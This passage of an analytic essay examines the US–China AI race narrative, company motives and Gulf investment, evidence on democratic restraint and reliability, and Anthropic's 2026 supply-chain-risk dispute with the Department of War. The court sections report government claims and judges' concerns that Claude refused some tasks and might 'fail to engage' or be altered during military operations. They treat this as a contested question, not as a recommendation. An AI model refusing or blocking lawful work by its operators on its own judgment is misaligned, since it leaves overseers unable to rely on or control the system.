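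Other companies have used the argument too. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could leave America behind China. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI. The Pentagon's budget requests for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in the energy companies, chips and data centres that he had argued America should build.

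Companies also used the story to fight regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year it joined OpenAI's Greg Brockman in launching Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer.

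These examples are good evidence that companies exploited the story, but most don't show that the speakers believed it was false. Anthropic used it to argue for tighter chip controls and Nvidia used it to argue for looser ones, so "beating China" is a weak reason for either policy unless someone explains how the policy would achieve that.

Transformer discloses a conflict of interest of its own. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. That makes its criticism of the two companies more credible, because it had some reason to be lenient with them.

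The article also questions whether China is racing to build AGI at all. China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, as a national AGI project would probably require. These facts weaken the claim that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI. They are weaker evidence that China would stop if America did, because the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI and the best Chinese models are only months behind America's.

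### Opposite accounts of the motive

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, thinks the promise of AGI benefits companies even without a Chinese rival. As long as AGI seems close, investors keep paying for data centres and governments have an excuse not to regulate. AI Now argues that warnings of catastrophe have the same effect, because they make flawed systems look all-powerful and feed the idea of an arms race. It recalls that in the 1980s fear of Japan helped the Reagan administration justify a billion-dollar computing programme that failed even by its own standards.

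AI Now also relied on a 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. AI Now's dismissal of existing models as shallow is harder to defend now that some can break into computer networks, but its point about who profits does not depend on the models being weak.

Some critics on the right accuse Anthropic of wanting too much regulation. In The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers*, Nathan Leamer argues that the company uses export controls to justify broader rules that only it could navigate. He thinks Anthropic ranks raw intelligence above price and reach because it sells expensive closed models. He also thinks restricting open models would hurt start-ups and universities while protecting Anthropic's market. Leamer runs Build American AI, an advocacy group affiliated with Leading the Future,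 so his allies also have an interest in the outcome.

In The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026), Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, suspects that Anthropic uses nationalist language to resist regulation, since Washington is likely to be more lenient with firms it considers vital to national security.

Leamer and Tokson can't both be right about what Anthropic wants from Washington. We can easily find a selfish reason whether a company supports or opposes a rule, so a plausible motive explains little until we compare it with what the company did.

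### Positions that cost Anthropic money or favour

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by firms from China or other countries it doesn't supply. It already refused customers inside China, but some Chinese firms had bought access through subsidiaries abroad. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the change could cost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and called it the first such public move by a major American AI firm. Anthropic's revenue was then running at a little over $5 billion a year, so it could afford the loss, though the sacrifice would be significant.

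Anthropic's sales ban also protected its business. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, but adds that these companies might also distil Anthropic's models to compete with American firms.

Anthropic has also supported binding rules. It endorsed SB 53, the 2025 California law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Amodei's proposed speed limits would bind his own company. Leamer's theory explains only part of this support. Complex rules may keep out start-ups, but Google and OpenAI can afford lawyers too, so the rules would give Anthropic little protection from its closest competitors.

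According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, the document a company issues before selling shares, that stricter Western rules could help competitors in less regulated places. This fits the view that Anthropic would lose something from regulation, though prospectuses list almost every conceivable risk.

The quarrel with the chip industry is weaker evidence of sacrifice. Chhabra asked senators to block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, "manufactured by any company". The request annoyed a supplier that Anthropic needs, but such a ban could also leave more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic. By its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but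 has pared gains since* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate it was earning that summer. Nvidia and TSMC were among six companies that bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside the listing, so the quarrel had evidently not ruined the relationship.

Anthropic has also lost favour with the US government. Fortune (2026) judged that it had a far rougher time in Trump's Washington than OpenAI, partly because of a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company told investors it might lose significant revenue as a result. That suggests it will accept losses for some of its principles, but the dispute was about the terms on which the Pentagon could use its models, and Anthropic could have given way and still argued that democracies should lead.

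### Investment from the Gulf

Anthropic at first ruled out money from the Gulf on moral and national security grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). On 20 July 2025 Amodei told his staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the memo, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes much of it. Amodei admitted the deals would enrich "dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he estimated the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought that without that money it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

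Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round later that year. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, according to EnterpriseAM. MGX invested again on 28 May, two weeks after Anthropic published its paper on keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian governments. The fund's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. The Intercept reported that a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab has linked him to the surveillance of dissidents. Anthropic did not provide a comment when The Intercept asked for one.

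Amodei expected the accusation of hypocrisy. In the memo, he called it a "Comms Headache" and blamed commentators who didn't understand the issues. He still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, and selling shares to a government is different from giving it the means to build frontier AI. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, so MGX can't outvote them. But Amodei conceded that investors would gain "some soft power" over the company, since it might want their money again.

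The difference between China and the UAE is harder to explain in terms of democracy. Anthropic said it imposed the September ban because an authoritarian government could force companies to help its spies. That worry applies at least as much to G42, which Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had set up access to Claude for their staff, although the records can't show how the staff used it.

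A defender can say that the UAE is an American partner and has no prospect of dominating the world. The distinction is reasonable, but it sorts autocracies by their power and their alignment with the United States, as Pax Silica does. The memo's main argument, that Anthropic must stay at the frontier, could also excuse almost any compromise as long as a less scrupulous competitor was willing to make the same one.

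### How much a motive should count

Two critics of Anthropic's motives see that a policy can be right even if the people promoting it profit from it. Tokson thinks the company's talk of democracy is cynical but generally supports its call for chip controls. Leamer, who accuses Anthropic of self-interest, wants to close loopholes in the controls and stop distillation.

Someone's motive for making a claim should affect how much their word counts as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks some claim about China has a 40 per cent chance of being true. A company that profits from the claim would make it 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent if it were false, so hearing it from the company should raise the reader's estimate only to 44 per cent. A neutral expert would make the claim 90 per cent of the time if it were true but only 20 per cent if it were false,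 so hearing it from the expert instead should raise the estimate to 75 per cent.

The company's statement is very weak evidence for its claim, but it doesn't lower the estimate below 40 per cent. It is a mistake to conclude that the claim is false because the company profits from it. Nvidia's claim that chip controls don't work and the Chinese government's complaints about those controls deserve equally little weight.

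Costly acts such as the ban on Chinese-owned customers are some evidence that Anthropic believes what it says, but not that it is right. People find it easier to believe what benefits them, so Amodei could be sincere and still overestimate the danger of falling behind.

### What outsiders can check

The discount applies to facts that only an interested party can see. It doesn't apply to public evidence, or to reasoning that anyone can examine. The five premises of Amodei's argument differ a good deal in this respect:

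| Premise | What outsiders can check | What rests on the proponents' word |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be the main source of national power | Tests of released models and the use of AI in current wars | What unreleased models can do |
| AI will free rulers from needing people's cooperation | Surveillance in countries such as China and the UAE | Very little, since this is mainly a forecast |
| A lead may compound | Whether the gap between American and Chinese models grows | How much AI speeds up research inside the labs |
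| Autocracies will build it if democracies hold back | Chinese plans, spending, chips and models | How much Chinese labs copy from American ones |
| Autocratic control would be far worse | Governments' past conduct and present laws | How AI companies would use their own power |

The figures on chips show why checking matters. Chhabra told senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that companies made perhaps 100 times as many of them. If both figures held for all chips, American output would be about 400 times China's. But the analysis that Anthropic cited five months later put Huawei at 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, which implies a ratio of only 25 to one. Both estimates indicate a wide American lead. They cover different years and companies, but the difference between them is large enough to make the first look exaggerated.

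Outsiders can't do the same for copying. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice, but they compete with the same Chinese labs. An independent auditor with access to the companies' logs could determine how much copying took place, but not how much it helped the Chinese labs.

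When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei pledged to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe, a promise that is hard to check in advance. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. In his reading, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The founders have enough votes that other shareholders can't force them to break the pledge, so it would be up to them whether to keep it while a competitor pulled ahead.

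## Whether democracies use power with restraint

Governments' past conduct is one part of Amodei's case that outsiders can check. Other countries could do little to limit a coalition with a decisive lead, so its members would have to restrain themselves, including towards people who cannot vote them out.

### Wars between democracies

The best-known evidence for democratic restraint is that democracies rarely, if ever, go to war with one another. Michael Doyle (not the Doyle who wrote on nuclear despotism) set out the pattern in "Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs" (1983). He compared lists of liberal states and of wars since 1816 and found no war between two securely liberal states. He argued, following Immanuel Kant, that citizens who must pay for a war are slow to approve one, and that liberal states respect governments that represent free people. But he warned that the same principles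 make liberal states distrust illiberal ones and fight them too readily.

In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), Bruce Russett and John Oneal tested the idea on pairs of countries, year by year, from the 1880s to 1992. They counted military threats and smaller clashes as well as wars, and allowed for distance, alliances, relative power, trade and shared membership of international organisations. The democracy score of the less democratic country mattered most, and the higher it was, the less likely the pair was to clash. Pairs that combined a strong democracy with a strong autocracy were especially prone to disputes.

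Counting smaller clashes helps because wars are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of the pairs of countries that might fight consist of two democracies, and that 30 wars break out at random. The chance that none is between democracies is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent, so the absence of such wars could easily be luck. If the share is 10 per cent, the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

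Sebastian Rosato's "The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory" (2003) accepts that democracies rarely fight each other but disputes the theory's explanation. If democracies respected self-government, he argues, they would not have conquered so many people. Liberal democracies fought in 66 of the 108 wars in a standard list of conflicts between states and peoples outside the state system, and half of those were against previously independent peoples. He also doubts that elections make leaders more cautious, since a dictator who loses a war risks prison, exile or death. He suspects that American power kept the peace among democracies after 1945.

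David Kinsella replied in "No Rest for the Democratic Peace" (2005) that colonial wars don't count against a theory about how democracies treat each other. He is right about the theory, but its narrow scope limits how much it supports Amodei's argument. It gives Japan or Germany a reason to trust an American lead, but offers much less reassurance to China, Vietnam or Saudi Arabia.

### Secret interventions

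Democracies have also acted secretly against other governments. Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018), which draws on declassified files, counts 64 covert and six open American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. The United States supported authoritarian forces in 44 of the covert operations, and at least six of them aimed to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian government. Twenty-five of the 64 brought the American-backed side to power.

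Dov Levin counted attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) to help one side in another country's national election. His dataset, published in 2019, lists 117 attempts between 1946 and 2000, of which the United States made 81 and the Soviet Union or Russia made 36. They occurred in about one in nine of the competitive elections he examined. In an earlier study, he estimated that such help raised the favoured side's vote share by about three percentage points on average.

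These totals show that an elected government can interfere repeatedly in other countries' elections. They don't show that democracies interfere more than autocracies, because Levin compares one democracy with one autocracy, and Moscow also had cruder methods, such as sending tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Alexander Downes and Mary Lauren Lilley examined Chile in "Overt Peace, Covert War?" (2010). After the socialist Salvador Allende came first in the 1970 presidential election, President Nixon ordered the CIA to keep him from taking office. Nixon hid the plan for a coup from the State Department, the Pentagon and the American ambassador. The plan failed, but the CIA spent about $8 million in Chile over the next three years, much of it on Allende's opponents. The Chilean army overthrew Allende in 1973.

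Downes and Lilley conclude that respect for a fellow democracy did not restrain Nixon, and that secrecy let him avoid the institutions that might have restrained him. A defender of the entente strategy can answer that Nixon needed secrecy because voters and Congress might have objected, so those institutions at least ruled out an open invasion. A Senate committee did expose the operation, but only in 1975. Cyberattacks and AI-written propaganda are easier to hide than an invasion and need fewer people, so a democracy with a lead in AI might also use them without its voters or legislature knowing.

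### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical case of a decisive lead is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Early in this period, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The bombs killed well over 100,000 people, most of them civilians, and the United States has not used nuclear weapons in war since.

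Some people wanted the United States to do more with its atomic advantage while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. President Truman never issued such an ultimatum. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, he supplied the city by air. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. In 1950 he called preventive war "the weapon of dictators".

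George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) examines why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had atomic bombs. Moral objections, a public tired of war and military weakness all played a part. The United States had only about nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

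We can't tell how Truman would have behaved if he could have disarmed the Soviet Union with little loss. Amodei describes that kind of advantage when he compares US Marines with medieval swordsmen, and no democracy has ever had such an advantage over a major rival. So neither the US nuclear monopoly nor any other historical case can show how a democracy would use a lead that large.

### Why Moscow refused the Baruch Plan

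The United States also offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to the negotiations, presented a plan to the UN. An international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, America would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

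The main difficulty was the order of the steps. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own programme while America still had its bombs. Even after America disposed of them, it would still know how to build more. The Soviet Union also expected America's friends to outvote it in the new authority, so it saw the veto as its main protection. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then work out the controls.

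In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin was determined to have his own bomb, so better terms might not have persuaded him.

Few states have offered to give up such a weapon, so the offer is some evidence of restraint. But a leading state's offer can look very different to the country that must disarm first. Under Amodei's 2024 plan, adversaries would similarly stop competing before they received the benefits.

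### AI surveillance by regime type

Democracies can also misuse power against their own people. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) looked for AI surveillance in 176 countries, using news reports, company documents and other public sources. He counted facial recognition, "smart city" systems that combine cameras and sensors, and policing software that analyses data. At least 75 countries used one or more of these tools:

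| Regime type | Share using AI surveillance |
|---|---|
| Liberal democracies | 51% |
| Electoral democracies | 41% |
| Electoral autocracies | 41% |
| Closed autocracies | 37% |

Liberal democracies probably come first partly because they are richer and publish more about what they buy. Feldstein thought autocracies were more likely to abuse the technology, but the index records only whether a country has it. A city that needs a judge's permission to search its camera footage counts the same as one that uses the footage to find protesters.

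The best evidence on repression comes from China. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched government purchases of facial recognition between 2013 and 2019 with more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. Local police bought more of the technology after unrest in their area. Good weather usually brings out more protesters, but this effect was weaker in places that had already bought more facial recognition. The companies that won the contracts later produced much more software, including products for private customers.

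This finding supports Amodei's fear that repression and innovation can reinforce each other. But the study covers one country and measures a decline in protests, not whether a regime can hold power permanently. We don't have a comparable study of whether police in democracies use AI to suppress protest.

"Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI" (2023), by the same four economists, counts 201 facial-recognition export deals by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy from China, especially in years of unrest, and their institutions tended to get worse around the same time. American sales did not show this bias towards autocracies. The economists could not show that the technology caused the institutional decline, since a government that is already becoming more repressive would also want more cameras.

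### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over what limits a democracy should observe in using AI. On 26 February Amodei published a statement refusing to give the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) unrestricted use of Claude. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he wrote that in a few cases AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values", and that current systems could not safely handle some uses.

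Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Anthropic's reasons alongside the government's documents. Anthropic argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also thought Claude was not reliable enough to decide whom to kill.

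The company's policy for military users had always contained both limits, though it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The department still gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two limits.

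### How the government responded

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, the department might label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The department was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave some of them six months to phase it out. He called the company "radical left" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

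Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the department's formal reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had sought a role in approving operations, had questioned Claude's use in one of them, and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Two days later he emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

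The department used two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, as Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation* explains. The courts reached opposite results:

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Section 4713, on federal supply chains |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
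| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

### What the courts decided

Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model once the department installed it. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*, the government also admitted that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on companies dealing with Anthropic. But Lin agreed that the department could choose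 another supplier.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, took a broader view of the danger. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that he read "manipulate" to cover limits that a company trains into its model, even if the company means no harm. The court pointed to tasks that Claude had refused and to a dispute over the model's use in an operation abroad. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

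The two courts could both be right about the technology. Anthropic can't alter a model that the department has already installed, but it trains the next one. Katsas made this point at the May hearing, saying that AI would be totally different three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But the department tests every new model before using it, and Lin noted that its records contained no explanation of why such tests would miss a hidden limit.

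Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the Washington case. She thought Congress wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three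 major cases since 2018.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September, before the courts had finished, department officials expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October. Other parts of the government still want the company's technology. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that approved public-sector security teams can now use Claude Mythos 5.2 to find software flaws.

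### A failure of checks or a company overruling voters

People who think democratic checks failed can point out that a president and a cabinet secretary tried to punish Anthropic by cutting it off from much of its market after it publicly objected to uses of AI that could threaten civil liberties. Congress had not written rules for those uses, so the argument took place in contract negotiations. The courts did limit the damage. A judge suspended the ban within a month, and Lin later ruled against it. But the Washington court let the department keep Anthropic out of defence work under the other law.

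People who see a company overruling an elected government point out that nobody voted for Amodei. The department asked only for lawful uses, and voters can replace the politicians who make the law. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank close to Trump, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. If that is accurate, officers might have had to ask a company for permission during a crisis.

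This second argument is a good reason to end the contract. It doesn't justify stopping a defence contractor from using Claude for its payroll, or threatening Anthropic's managers with prosecution. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers, so the government could have kept control of its military decisions without punishing the company. The first reading is too strong if it treats the loss of a contract as persecution.

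OpenAI's contracts make the department's position harder to understand. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says these contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The exact terms may differ, especially on who decides whether a use is allowed. But if OpenAI's description is accurate, the department could accept limits on both uses from a supplier it trusted.

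The dispute shows that the US government wanted every power the law allowed, at a time when, by Amodei's account, the law still let agencies buy Americans' personal data in bulk. It doesn't show that the government was using Claude to watch Americans or planned to do so. An AI company that refuses to help can act as a check, much as soldiers can by refusing an illegal order. The check fails if the government can find another willing supplier, so a law that applied to every agency and every model would protect Americans better.

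## Whether democracies keep their promises

A government that behaves well today can change its policy after the next election. This matters because, under Amodei's bargain, other countries would give up something early, such as their own frontier projects, in return for benefits that arrive over many years. A country that stopped building and then lost its access to American models might be too far behind to start again.

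### Why elections cut both ways

Elections can give leaders a reason to keep their promises. Voters who care about their country's reputation may want to remove a leader who has damaged it, and they can do that more easily in a democracy than in a dictatorship. *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2015) cites experiments in which people were much more willing to support military action for an ally than for another country. Foreign governments can add to the pressure by refusing to cooperate until a leader who broke a promise leaves office. In the mathematical model in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, citizens respond by removing that leader, provided the burden of doing so isn't too great.

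Open debate helps too, because foreign governments can find out which politicians oppose a deal before signing it. Courts can hold a government to its contracts and its own laws, but they seldom enforce promises to other countries. When President Carter announced in December 1978 that he would end America's defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case a year later. Congress helped Taiwan more than the courts did, by passing a law that kept American arms sales going.

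Elections also bring in leaders who never made the promise and may have campaigned against it. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) add in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* that following policy takes time and effort, which gives organised interest groups an advantage over ordinary voters. When the government changes, different groups gain influence and may want different policies. American chip rules, for example, changed direction more than once in 2025.

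If each new president is 80 per cent likely to keep a promise (an invented figure), the promise has a 64 per cent chance of surviving two changes of president. In the earlier example of an open club, a country needed to be 90 per cent sure of the benefits before it would join. For a promise to be that safe, each new president would have to be about 95 per cent likely to keep it.

### What the alliance studies found

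Most of the research on this question concerns military alliances. *Democratic states and commitment in international relations* (Gaubatz, 1996) found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than those between non-democracies or between a democracy and a non-democracy. But an alliance can last because nobody tests it, so its duration alone doesn't show that its members keep their promises.

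Leeds (2003) found in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* that once a war had started, allies kept their commitments about 75 per cent of the time. Democracies were less likely than other states to break theirs, but major powers were more likely to. The United States is both, so her results don't clearly favour trusting it.

Gartzke and Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion, that democracies were less reliable allies, by looking at whether countries actually intervened in their allies' wars. They also explained differently why democratic alliances last. If a democracy's informal promises are unreliable, its partners have more reason to insist on a formal treaty and keep it in force.

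Changes of leadership seem to do less harm than this theory predicts. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) compares new leaders who relied on the same supporters as their predecessors with those who relied on different ones. It concludes that a change of supporters put alliances at risk, but that democratic institutions reduced this risk. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) argues that democratic rules give new leaders fewer opportunities to change foreign policy and less to gain from doing so.

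Trade agreements may be a better comparison than wars for a deal about chips and models. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) studied disputes at the World Trade Organization and found that a change of leader greatly increased the risk of a dispute in autocracies but not in democracies. Democratic leaders started more disputes overall, though starting one means accusing another country of breaking the rules.

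Some of the disagreement about alliances comes from what democracies promise. Chiba and colleagues examined treaties signed between 1815 and 2003. They found that alliances among democracies were more likely to require only that members consult one another in a crisis, and that their defence pacts were more likely to apply only under certain conditions. For example, when the United States joined a South-East Asian defence treaty in 1954, it limited its duty to fight to cases of communist aggression, so it did not have to defend Pakistan against India.

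An ally that stays out of a war under such a treaty has kept its word, but it counts as unreliable in a study of who intervened. Leeds's findings and those of Gartzke and Gleditsch could therefore both be right, because democracies may keep their written promises and still help less often than their partners hoped.

Nieman and Gibler think democracies appear to be more reliable allies because of geography. Democracies cluster in peaceful regions, where allies rarely have to fight for one another and so have few chances to break their word. In *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, they accounted for this and found democracies no more reliable than other states. Alliances formed during conflicts were especially unreliable, which is a bad sign for an AI coalition formed during a race.

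Later studies estimate that allies of all kinds keep their word less than 75 per cent of the time. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) puts the figure at 50 per cent for 1816 to 2003, with a sharp fall after the Second World War. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* estimates that allies fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances tested by war over two centuries. It also finds a lower rate after 1945, but attributes much of the fall to a few closely related cases.

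All these figures are below the 90 per cent in the club example, but they probably understate how reliable alliances are. Attackers prefer victims whose allies seem likely to stay away, so the firmest alliances are the least likely to be tested.

### Britain and the McMahon Act

Britain's nuclear partnership with the United States is the closest case to the AI bargain. British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, and their government expected to share the results. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec in August 1943 to pool their countries' work. In September 1944 they agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it.

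Both agreements were secret. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials could not find his copy of the second one because somebody had misfiled it. Most members of Congress knew about neither agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor. President Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, and it stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country, including Britain. Senator McMahon later told Churchill that he would have written a different law if he had known about the agreements.

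The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. In 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, Congress relaxed the law, and the United States and Britain signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that restored their cooperation.

Britain recovered from the broken promise partly because it could build the bomb alone, which made it a more useful partner. A country that gave up frontier AI in return for access would have no such fallback if Washington issued another order like the June 2026 one on Anthropic's best models.

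### Ukraine and Iran

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, though Moscow kept control of the codes needed to launch them. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads. On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Russia broke its promise when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

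The United States and Britain did not break their promises to Ukraine, because they had never promised to defend it. American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a duty to fight. This is the kind of careful commitment that Chiba and colleagues describe. After 2022, Congress went well beyond that commitment and approved about $175 billion in spending related to the war. In March 2025, however, the Trump administration stopped arms deliveries and intelligence sharing for about a week.

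Ukraine received the practical benefits it had bargained for, including fuel for its power stations and American money to dismantle missiles, but an open-ended promise about other countries' future behaviour failed. Aschenbrenner proposed that the coalition promise not to use its AI against countries that stop building, which would be the same kind of promise.

The Iran nuclear agreement of July 2015 is a clearer example of a democracy going back on a deal. Iran sent about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, removed roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges and filled a reactor core with concrete. The United States and the EU then lifted their main nuclear sanctions in January 2016. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits, but President Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, arguing that the limits expired too soon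 and did not cover Iran's missiles.

Iran had some warning that the United States might withdraw. President Obama had not submitted the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, and in March 2015, 47 Republican senators told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it. Iran had also kept its expertise and put most of the removed centrifuges in storage. From 2019 it exceeded the agreement's limits step by step, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

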